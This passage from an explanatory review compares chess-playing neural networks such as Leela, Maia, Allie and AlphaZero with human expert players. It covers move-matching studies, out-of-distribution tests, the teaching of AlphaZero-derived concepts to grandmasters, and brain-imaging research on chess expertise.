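The players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to squares that mattered for the smothered mate. Psychologists call it the *Einstellung effect* when a familiar idea blocks a better one. It reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations (roughly 600 rating points) weaker, although it affected the strongest players less. Saariluoma's masters, who usually chose a long familiar mate over a short unusual one, may have shown the same effect.

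In both people and Leela's network, something that usually works prevents a better choice in an unusual position, but the errors differ. The experts' familiar solution still won the game, while the network's quiet move often gives up the win. The smothered mate includes a queen sacrifice, so the experts' error came from attachment to a familiar idea rather than a preference for safety. Their eye movements suggest that the first idea kept them from examining the better one, whereas the network still contains information about the solution when it outputs another move.

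The order also differs, because the experts thought of the familiar idea first and it blocked later ones. In a forgotten puzzle, the solution appears in an earlier layer and the safe move replaces it later. But layers are steps in a calculation that always run in the same order, and they need not correspond to successive thoughts. For a closer comparison, researchers could give players the forgotten puzzles, record the first move that occurs to them within a few seconds, and see whether they later reject a correct sacrifice for a quiet move.

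## Networks that play without search and how well they match human moves

Complete games test a network on whatever positions arise, unlike puzzles and experiments that alter its activations, which use positions that researchers have selected. People have also played more than a billion recorded games online, so researchers can give a network a position from one of these games and check whether it chooses the move that the person played.

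### How strong a network can be without search

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish 16. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish analyse each legal move for 50 milliseconds. The network learned from the resulting 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. It played at grandmaster level in fast games against people on Lichess.

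To play at that level, the network needs about 30 passes to choose a move, because it estimates the chance of winning for each legal move separately and plays the highest. In completely won positions it tended to drift between several winning plans, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves. Its rating was much lower against other programs than against people. One possible reason is that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Another is that they play on in lost positions where people would resign, which gives the network more chances to go wrong.

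Newer networks play better with much less computation. The Leela transformer that Monroe and colleagues tested earned a higher rating than the older network with one pass per move, using 7.6 billion arithmetic operations instead of 427 billion. Scoring the position after every legal move raised the transformer's rating from 2374 to 2466 and its success on puzzles from 93.5% to 97.2%.

Full engines are still far ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, although these come from a different pool of players.

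"Without search" means only that the program around the network doesn't search. The network's layers may still compute with future moves, as the experiments on Leela showed, and we can't tell from strong play alone whether they do. But the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained can't have memorised its answers, because nearly every game reaches positions that were not in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues point out that a transformer might carry out the steps of a search one layer after another, which would make extra layers useful. They compared small networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. The two-layer network solved 54.7% of puzzles and the sixteen-layer network solved 81.3%, with no further improvement at thirty-two layers. The trend wasn't smooth, since the four-layer network did worst, at 40.5%. But extra layers could also help a network that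 only recognises patterns, by letting it combine small patterns into larger ones.

### Predicting the move a person will play

The Maia networks are trained to predict human moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, kept AlphaZero's type of network but replaced the self-play games with human ones. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. For each position, training reduces −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move the person played, whether or not that move was good.

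The usual score is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the network's most probable move is the one the person played. Researchers leave out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

Even a perfect model of human play would match well below 100% of human moves. Suppose that in some position half of all 1500-rated players choose move A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. The training loss is lowest when the network gives those probabilities, but its top choice will match only half of the players.

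A network that always plays its top choice can also play better than the players it imitates. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest make six different mistakes, 10% each, the network will choose the best move every time. To reproduce the players' error rate, it has to pick moves at random according to its probabilities.

### Is a weak player like a shallow search?

Websites often make a chess engine beatable by limiting how many moves ahead it can search. If weaker players were minimax searchers with less depth, such an engine should predict their moves well. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested Stockfish at depths from 1 to 15 and versions of Leela from different stages of training. The table gives the rating band whose moves each program matched best.

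| Program | Best-matched rating band | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 1900 | 52.9% |

Limiting Stockfish's depth made it weaker without making it more like a weak player. Every version matched strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and depth 5 matched human moves less well than depth 1. The deepest search available was the best Stockfish setting for predicting even a beginner's moves.

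These results are a serious problem for depth-limited minimax as a model of human play, but the test covers Stockfish's evaluation function as well as its search. The results don't show that beginners never calculate, because a beginner who looks two moves ahead but judges the resulting positions badly would also disagree with Stockfish.

Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did, and matching these is more informative than matching good moves. Maia still predicted mistakes less accurately than good moves.

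### From Maia to Maia-3

*Maia-2* replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that treats a game as a sentence and each move as a word. Allie also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, went back to using board positions as input, with one list of numbers for each square, as in Leela's transformer. Its input also includes the seven previous positions.

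Monroe and colleagues compared the programs on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games:

| Program | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
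| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Including the previous positions in the input to a small version of Maia-3 raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain at low ratings. The current position shows nearly everything about which moves are legal, so the earlier positions probably help by revealing something about the player, such as a plan or a weakness. A person who looks at an unfamiliar diagram for five seconds doesn't have that information.

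Accuracy in predicting the moves of low- and middle-rated players seems to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that these players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, which leaves little for a better network to learn. Strong players are more consistent and harder to understand, and Maia-3 made its largest gains in predicting their moves, up to 5 percentage points over earlier networks without search.

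*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) describes a newer network that matches human moves slightly more often than Maia-3. It uses the same basic design but also takes the players' remaining time as input. On games from May 2026, filtered in the usual way, it matched 57.88% of moves and Maia-3 matched 57.46%. With fast games and time scrambles included, the figures were 56.79% and 55.45%. The two networks also differ in their training data, but most of the new network's advantage in severe time trouble disappeared when the researchers gave it clock information from the wrong positions.

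### Does search make a network more human-like?

Adding ten MCTS simulations per move to the original Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more simulations made no further difference. If players combine recognition with selective search, a little search might have been expected to improve the predictions. A likely reason it didn't is that search corrects mistakes, including the ones that people make.

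Allie's results depend on the player's rating. Zhang and colleagues used the predicted thinking time to decide how much to search:

number of simulations = c × predicted thinking time, rounded down

Monroe and colleagues set the constant c so that the search averaged 50 simulations per move. Search raised accuracy in matching human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9% over all positions, but it gave a clear advantage for players rated 2300 and above. Earlier work by Athul Paul Jacob and others, which they cite, also found slightly better matches with a specially adapted search.

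The effect on strength was much larger. Zhang and colleagues had Maia and several versions of Allie play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table shows how the three main versions of Allie performed against opponents rated around 2500.

| Version of Allie | Performance rating against 2500-rated players | Overall move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2136 | 55.7% |
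| 50 simulations for every move | 2318 | 55.9% |
| More simulations where people think longer | 2528 | 55.9% |

The rating rose by nearly 400 points with almost no change in average move-matching accuracy. A decent player finds most moves in a game anyway, and a few critical decisions can determine the result. Move-matching accuracy counts all moves equally, so it can miss a large difference in skill.

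Allie played better when it searched longer in positions where people think longer, but it matched human moves no better than with a fixed amount of search. Search improved the match at high ratings, which is some evidence that strong players search, but it may only mean that search made up for weaknesses in Allie's network. Maia-3 predicts human moves better than Allie with search, even though Maia-3 does not search.

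All of these comparisons used fast games, mostly blitz, in which players have only seconds for most moves. This favours a network without search. None of these studies shows that the same networks would be as good at predicting moves that players chose after ten minutes of calculation.

### Deeper layers at higher ratings

Maia-3 takes a rating as input, so researchers can make it play like a beginner or a master without changing its weights. In September 2026, David Litman used this in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* to find out which layers matter at each rating. He used the 23-million-weight version, which has eight layers with 16 attention heads each.

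Litman removed the output of one head at a time and measured how much the network's raw score for a particular move changed. He then calculated the average layer, giving more weight to heads with larger effects:

average layer = sum of (layer number × effect) / sum of effects

Suppose removing a head in layer 2 changes the score by 2 and removing one in layer 5 changes it by 1. The average layer, weighted by effect, is (2 × 2 + 5 × 1) / 3 = 3. If the effect in layer 5 doubles at a higher rating, the average rises to (4 + 10) / 4 = 3.5, even though the effect in layer 2 is unchanged.

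Litman looked mainly at forks that attack the king and queen. As he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average layer rose at every step:

| Piece giving the fork | Shift in average layer |
|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.52 |
| Rook | 0.52 |
| Bishop | 0.55 |
| Knight | 0.88 |

The cause was similar to the one in the invented example. One head in layer 2 had roughly the same effect for all four pieces, but one head in layer 5 and another in layer 7 became four to eight times as influential for knight forks. The layer 5 head's attention follows the way a knight moves.

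Litman notes that the direction of the shift matches van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that human planning depth grows with expertise. But planning depth is the number of moves a player looks ahead, whereas a layer is a stage of the network's calculation. Maia-3 runs all eight layers at every rating, so it doesn't calculate for longer when it imitates a master.

His own results give little support to a closer parallel. If deeper layers meant looking further ahead, longer checkmates should have shifted more as the rating rose. The extra shift, measured against the best other move in the same position, was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. Knight forks, which win the queen almost immediately, had an extra shift of 0.51 layers.

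Quiet moves also shifted to deeper layers, as did blunders that simply lose a piece, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers. The network gave these blunders less probability at higher ratings, so the shift doesn't merely reflect growing confidence in a move. These blunders also don't require a longer calculation than good moves.

The measurements don't rule out that Maia-3 looks further ahead at higher ratings. Long mates might depend on deeper layers at every rating, in which case the amount of shift would not show the difference. A more direct test would be to alter the activations on the square where a later move lands, as researchers did with Leela, and see whether this has a larger effect at 2500 than at 700.

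### Unfamiliar boards

Strange positions should weaken a pattern recogniser's play more than that of a program that searches. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-weight transformer to predict Stockfish's best move in a single pass. They left out of the training data every position that could arise only after a pawn had promoted, such as one with three white queens, then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones.

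| Test positions | Legal moves | Agrees with Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Games with extra promoted pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Invented boards with up to 4 rooks and 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Nothing prevented the network from choosing an illegal move, so it had to learn the rules from examples. Its moves were mostly legal even on boards unlike any in its training. The same was true of Allie, whose first choice in games of randomly chosen moves was legal 99.9% of the time, and 96.6% when its king was in check.

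Agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret because it depends on how many good moves a position has. A Chess960 starting position has at most 20 legal moves, several of them equally sensible, so a low match with Stockfish's first choice and a high match with its top ten are both unsurprising. Puzzles avoid this problem because they usually have only one good move. The network solved 58.8% of 1,000 ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of 1,000 puzzles with extra promoted pieces, a difference that chance could explain.

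The loss was clearer in complete games. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess, the network finished third of the six players, about 105 rating points above the average of its opponents. In Chess960, it finished fifth, about 130 points below their average. Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, so the relative loss of about 240 points suggests that the network relied partly on familiar arrangements.

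On Lichess, where the opponents included people, the network had almost the same rating in standard chess (1550) as in Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also lose some strength when they can't use memorised openings and familiar patterns. That would fit the sharp fall in experts' recall on random boards. But the two ratings come from separate pools, and the researchers couldn't control who played against the network. Its rating was higher than those of 48.5% of players in the standard pool, but only 42.9% in the Chess960 pool.

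Full minimax fits these results less well than either a pure recogniser or a selective searcher guided by recognition. To tell the recogniser from the selective searcher, researchers would have to measure how much of the loss a player can recover by thinking longer, because a network limited to one pass can't recover any of it that way.

### Why the same moves can come from different procedures

A network can learn to imitate the weaker moves people make in time trouble without being short of time itself. Dziwniel and Lu compared two versions of a network, one with information about the clock and one without. People with less than 5% of their time left lost an average of 1.36 pawns per move, as measured by Stockfish, compared with 0.60 when they had plenty of time. In severe time trouble, the version without clock information played about 0.15 pawns per move better than people did, while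 the version with it came within 0.014 pawns of the human average.

The clock caused much of the difference. On positions from time scrambles in real games, people blundered 11.6% of the time and the clock-aware network 11.4%. When the researchers gave the network the same positions with plenty of time on the clock, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

People in time trouble have less time to search and check their moves. The network performs the same number of steps however much time is left, but it has learned which mistakes people make under time pressure and reproduces them.

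In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a network imitating weak players. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at its lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher settings. They then used linear probes to look for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. The network therefore contained information about the threats even when it played as if it had overlooked them.

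Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns Maia-2's activations into moves. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. A final layer trained only on activations from the highest rating setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. Maia-2's activations at the lowest rating setting therefore already contained most of the information needed to find the stronger move.

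However, the researchers had to train a separate final layer for each concept and test it on positions where that concept mattered. These layers generally did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts. In effect, the researchers identified the kind of problem for the network, and recognising the kind of problem is a large part of chess skill.

A human beginner may similarly leave a queen where the opponent can take it because they didn't look for the threat during the game, even though they could see it when asked. So Maia-2's hidden knowledge doesn't prove that it differs from a beginner. We can't tell from its moves alone whether the beginner it imitates failed to see the threat or saw it and didn't act on it.

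## Teaching grandmasters concepts found in AlphaZero

Probes for known concepts and move-matching tests can only detect what a network shares with people. AlphaZero plays much better than any person, so its network may also contain useful ideas that players haven't discovered. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for such ideas and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. There was a precedent in Go, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, with the 37th move of their second game in 2016. The journal version of the chess study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), adds the players' raw scores.

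### From two lines of play to a concept

Training a linear probe requires labelled positions, but people can't label positions for a concept they don't know, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead of labels. From any position, MCTS produces a preferred line and many inferior ones, which have lower values or fewer visits. If AlphaZero selects a line because it makes the pieces more active, for example, some measure of activity should be higher along that line than along the others.

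To find such a measure, the researchers looked for a vector v, a list with one weight for each activation in a layer, that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every turn t up to T

Here z⁺(t) denotes the activations t turns into the preferred line, z⁻(t) denotes those t turns into the inferior line, and v · z is the sum of the activations weighted by v. Minimising the total size of the weights makes v sparse, as the L1 penalty does in a probe.

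Suppose a layer had only three activations (an invented example):

| Turn | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 5, 1, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, −1, 3 |

The weights (0.5, 0, 0) give the preferred line scores of 2 and 2.5 and the inferior line scores of 1 and 1.5, so only the first activation is needed. But as printed, the problem has a trivial solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible size. To work, the problem needs an extra condition, such as requiring the preferred line to score at least 1 point higher.

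The full method follows lines for 5 or 10 turns and can add inferior lines that branch off later. It can also reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. The positions came from AlphaZero's self-play games. To focus on ideas it learned late in training, Schut and colleagues kept 3,974 positions in which the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves.

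They tested the method on concepts people already know. Vectors trained on labelled strategic themes satisfied 92% of the constraints on new examples, while a random vector would satisfy about half. Pushing the network's activations along these vectors also helped it solve more puzzles on the same themes, so the network seems to use these directions when it chooses a move. Lomasov and colleagues tried three kinds of probe on another chess network and found that similar sparse vectors were the most accurate for all six of their themes.

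These checks don't show that an unlabelled vector represents a real concept. A problem built from one position has at most a few dozen constraints and up to 16,384 weights, so a solution almost always exists, even if it applies only to that position. Finding real concepts therefore depends mostly on the filters.

### Testing whether a concept is teachable and new

To test whether a vector captured something general, Schut and colleagues looked for other positions in which it scored AlphaZero's preferred line above an inferior one at every turn. They called these positions *prototypes*. For the student, they used the latest earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final network's in less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

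In the reported examples, the student network learned as much about a concept from 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The next filter asked whether a concept was new to people. The researchers passed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from k directions of each kind:

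novelty = (error using k directions from human games) − (error using k directions from AlphaZero's games)

If the human directions left an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's left 0.20, the novelty would be 0.10. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every k tested. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

The comparison favours AlphaZero because the concept vectors came from its own games. A familiar idea could pass as new if AlphaZero uses it more often than people do, or in different kinds of position. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may closely resemble known ones, and they count an unfamiliar use of a familiar idea as new.

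### Comparing the ranks of human and AlphaZero positions

Before searching for concepts, the researchers wanted evidence that AlphaZero's games contained anything new. They made a table of the activations for 17,184 positions from its games, with one row per position and one column per activation, and a second table for the same number of positions from grandmaster games. The *rank* of a table is the number of independent directions in which its rows extend. For example, if one column is always twice another, the two together add only one direction.

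| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Last layer of the main network | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| First layer of the policy branch | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The two sets of positions have almost the same rank in the input, but AlphaZero's set has a rank about 5% higher in the last layer of the main network. Greater variety in the raw positions therefore doesn't explain the difference. Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in the two layers where AlphaZero's games had a clearly higher rank.

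The extra 412 directions in the last layer can't be counted as 412 new concepts, because a direction can reflect any detail that the network distinguishes, including unusual pawn structures with no strategic value. The network also learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may simply represent familiar kinds of positions in more detail. The human table shows how AlphaZero's network represents positions that grandmasters reached. It doesn't show what the grandmasters understood, since a player may know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

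### A queen retreat instead of an attack

In one prototype, for example, White's queen and rooks are active on the kingside, where Black's king is weak on f8. Schut and colleagues say that most players would capture with the rook on h5 (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1, so that it can go to c4 and the other pieces can move towards the queenside. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

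The main line in the preprint runs for 15 turns. White's rooks go to e1 and c2, the bishop goes to a4 to attack the pawn on c6, and the e-pawn advances. White then gives up the bishop for the c6 pawn, and Black's queen recaptures. Finally, White's knight moves from c5 to b3, attacking a black rook and opening the c-file for White's rook to attack the queen. This tactic works only because the earlier moves put the pieces in place.

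A grandmaster who analysed the position for a limited time chose Rxh5. Schut and colleagues suggest that people are "primed" to keep playing on the kingside, while AlphaZero changes plans more easily. Such priming would resemble the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea blocks a better one. But the grandmaster thought Rxh5 was the only way for White to equalise, which doesn't sound like the reasoning of someone carried away by an attack. The player may have examined the queenside plan and misjudged it, or never considered it.

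### The experiment with four grandmasters

The preprint names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player, and worked at home in three phases:

- Before teaching, players had two hours to choose a move in four puzzles per concept and write down their thoughts.
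- During teaching, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and main lines.
- After teaching, they had two hours to solve four new puzzles per concept, without seeing AlphaZero's moves.

The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first and last phases. They never named or described the concepts, or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written reasoning was wrong.

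| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +11 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. On one concept, one grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. In one of its opening puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn into advancing to h6, then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3, and later called AlphaZero's move "clever". The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and bishop several moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

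The players described other ideas as "something new" and "not natural", but they didn't find everything unfamiliar. In one puzzle, a grandmaster gave up a bishop for an attack, while AlphaZero defended a pawn and kept a lasting advantage. The player admitted the sacrifice was "too emotional" and called AlphaZero's choice technically strong but still "within [the] human perspective".

### How much of the improvement came from the concepts?

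Of the 13 concepts, players improved on 8, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept (standard error 0.12), which Schut and colleagues describe as statistically significant. They call the result a proof of concept, and four players are too few to show how well grandmasters in general would learn.

That standard error looks too small. The changes are whole numbers, and any set of 13 that fits this breakdown has a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The average would then be at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, not 7. If each of the ten nonzero changes had been equally likely to be an increase or a decrease, at least eight would have been increases about 5% of the time. The evidence therefore suggests some improvement, but it is much less decisive than the published figure implies.

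There was also no control group. The players may have done better because they had become used to the puzzles, or because the teaching phase had led them to expect quiet, counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this kind of priming, but argue that elite players already look for unusual ideas routinely. That makes a large priming effect less likely but doesn't rule it out. At least one player, Kramnik, had already studied hundreds of AlphaZero's games for the earlier work on how it learns.

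The experiment with student networks included a control that the human experiment lacked, a group of students trained on random AlphaZero positions. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved even on random positions, and by more than the control group did. Prototypes therefore seem to teach something general as well as the particular concept. The same could be true for people, which is a reason for caution about the grandmasters' results. To separate the two effects, researchers could test grandmasters on new puzzles for concepts they had studied and for concepts they had not.

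The scoring is noisy in both directions. After the teaching phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong even if they had partly learned the idea. In some positions, AlphaZero's move was no better than the alternatives. In one puzzle, a drawn ending, AlphaZero's move forced the draw at once. The grandmaster objected that Black could keep trying to win without risk, and that "practically no one would play it".

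### Prior beliefs about which ideas apply

Schut and colleagues conjecture that strong players miss these moves, despite knowing most of the ideas behind them, because they have prior beliefs about which concepts matter in a given position. Beginners learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, and these rules may still guide where experts look. AlphaZero learned without such rules, and in the researchers' examples it gives less weight to material and moves more freely between the two sides of the board.

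This account fits one player's failure to learn a concept that involved gaining space and activity while behind in material. After the teaching phase, the player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. The rook would be badly placed there, according to AlphaZero's evaluation.

AlphaZero also has prior beliefs, though the researchers say that it forms its own. Its policy output, which guides the search, is a prior. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's network, which also learned from self-play, can abandon a winning sacrifice because it favors safe moves. The difference is that grandmasters' beliefs come partly from teachers and human opponents, while AlphaZero's come from self-play.

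Other differences between AlphaZero and people could produce the same choices. AlphaZero ran up to 10,000 simulations per puzzle, so it could safely play moves that a person would consider too risky to calculate. People also have limited time and energy, and play against opponents who make mistakes. To test the conjecture, researchers could ask players to evaluate the position at the end of AlphaZero's line. A player who judges it correctly but never considered the line probably lacked the idea, while one who misjudges it has trouble with evaluation.

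### Learning from examples and from words

The grandmasters studied sets of puzzles on one theme, as chess students often do, but they weren't told the theme. If they did learn the concepts, an expert can pick up a new idea from a few examples without a definition. This is compatible with template theory, in which a familiar type of position can bring a plan to mind. The players had only four examples per concept, so they were probably attaching new plans to positions they already understood rather than building new templates.

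The puzzles for one concept can look very different. In the bishop example, White provokes a pawn move in the opening, while in another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to advance a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what these positions have in common. If the players carried knowledge from one puzzle to another, it probably wasn't knowledge of a particular group of pieces, which supports psychologists who think that experts also perceive positions in terms of plans. But a vague lesson such as "consider quiet moves on the other side of the board" would carry over just as easily. Asking the players to sort the puzzles by concept would show whether they had learned the categories. Their written comments show that they put the ideas into their own words, so the learning wasn't purely perceptual.

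*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words for machine concepts, much as chess players needed "fork" and "pin" to discuss the game efficiently. A new word would also discourage researchers from assuming that a concept matches a familiar one. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a language model connected to AlphaZero could tutor a player in conversation, choosing puzzles just beyond the player's understanding. Neither paper tests its proposal on chess players.

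Existing words can help if they describe actual moves. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had language models describe an engine's plans for 100 puzzles, then tested whether the descriptions improved play against several replies by the opponent. Descriptions of the engine's lines helped both people and language models. In the tests with language models, naming only the relevant concepts usually helped little. Knowing that a position involves a fork doesn't tell a player which move to make, which may be one reason to teach with worked examples.

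Some evidence from Go suggests that people can learn from a program's moves on a larger scale. A 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues, cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), found that human play improved after AlphaGo as players broke with traditional strategies. *AI Finds A Way* attributes this change to AlphaGo's unconventional play. Players could also have improved by memorising the moves that programs recommend, without understanding the ideas behind them.

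*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) also compares strong and weak continuations, but without looking inside a chess network. A language model writes short programs that test for features such as a trapped bishop. The method keeps the features that occur more often in winning positions and uses them to explain why one move is better than another. Many of these features are familiar, such as extra material or the bishop pair, so the method mostly puts known ideas into words.

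Fifteen titled players compared these explanations with ones that the same language models wrote without the method. They preferred the explanations written with the method in 59.9% of 232 judgements, but the range of uncertainty was 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. The study didn't test whether the explanations improved anyone's play.

Press and Golubev's most useful idea for future teaching experiments is *nearby negatives*, positions that closely resemble the good examples but lack the advantage. An explanation scores well only if it also excludes these. In the grandmaster experiment, AlphaZero's idea worked in every puzzle, so a player who had only learned to favour unusual moves could have improved. If the ordinary move had been best in some similar-looking puzzles, only players who knew when the idea applied would have done well on both kinds.

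## Comparing networks with the brains of expert players

Researchers can record every activation in a chess network, but they usually study a player's brain from outside the skull. Most imaging studies of expert players use *functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI), which measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called *voxels*, often about 3 millimetres across, and measures them about every two seconds. The blood response lags behind neural activity by several seconds, so fMRI is better at showing where activity differs than when.

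### Recognising pieces and recognising patterns

Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, scanned 8 experts with an average rating of 2108 and 15 occasional players. In the chess task, players had to decide whether a board contained exactly four knights and bishops. In the control task, they had to decide whether it held exactly 15 pieces, which doesn't require telling one piece from another. Half the boards came from master games and half had the pieces on random squares.

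The experts took about half as long as the novices in the chess task but were no faster in the control task. On normal boards, the experts' second fixation landed much closer to a knight or bishop than their first did. This did not happen on random boards, or for novices on either kind. The experts still did better than the novices on random boards, apparently because they could identify a piece without looking straight at it.

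The scans showed a similar division. Areas near the junction of the occipital and temporal lobes, towards the back of the brain, were more active in experts than in novices on both normal and random boards. Bilalić and colleagues link these areas to recognising individual pieces. Parts of the collateral sulci, two folds on the underside of the brain, were more active on normal boards than on random ones, but only in experts. The researchers link these to recognising patterns. Neither difference was significant in the control task, so familiarity with chess boards alone doesn't explain them.

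The analysis covered the first second of each trial, when both groups made about the same number of fixations but the experts found more of the target pieces. The researchers think this is why regions involved in speech and movement were also more active in experts, who were counting faster and closer to pressing a button. Some differences in a brain scan can therefore result from recognising the pieces sooner.

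It is also hard to tell what a brain region computes from how active it is. In *It Takes Two*, Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues (2011) asked players either to name a piece or to decide whether it gave check. Both experts and novices used areas on the left side of the brain, and experts also used areas on the right that novices did not. But no area's activity differed between the two tasks at the study's usual threshold, even though only the check task requires working out a relation between pieces.

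### The dispute over the face area

The *fusiform face area*, also on the underside of the brain, responds strongly to faces. Some researchers think it is specialised for faces, and others think it serves any kind of visual expertise. Chess is a useful test of these views because a chess position doesn't look like a face, though experts may perceive both as wholes.

Bilalić (2013), in *Fusiform Face Area in Chess Expertise*, showed 12 experts and 14 novices a series of faces, single pieces and full positions, and asked whether each picture matched the one before. The experts' fusiform face area responded more than the novices' to full positions (p = 0.039), but not to faces or single pieces. A second experiment, with only two pieces on the board, found no difference between the groups. A 2011 study by the same group had already found the effect with full positions, even when players only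 had to count the pieces.

Krawczyk and colleagues (2011) used a similar task and found no sign that the face area responded more to chess boards in experts. Bartlett and colleagues, from the same group, added five masters and five mid-level players to that experiment and again found no effect of skill. Their 11 masters had an average rating of 2469, about 350 points above Bilalić's experts, so a lack of skill can't explain the missing effect. But including mid-level players in the less skilled group could have narrowed the gap between the groups. With samples this small, a result just inside the threshold for significance doesn't necessarily conflict with one outside it.

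Both groups found that the face area responded at least as strongly to random boards as to normal ones. A region that stored familiar patterns should respond more strongly to normal boards, so the face area is probably not where players store their chunks.

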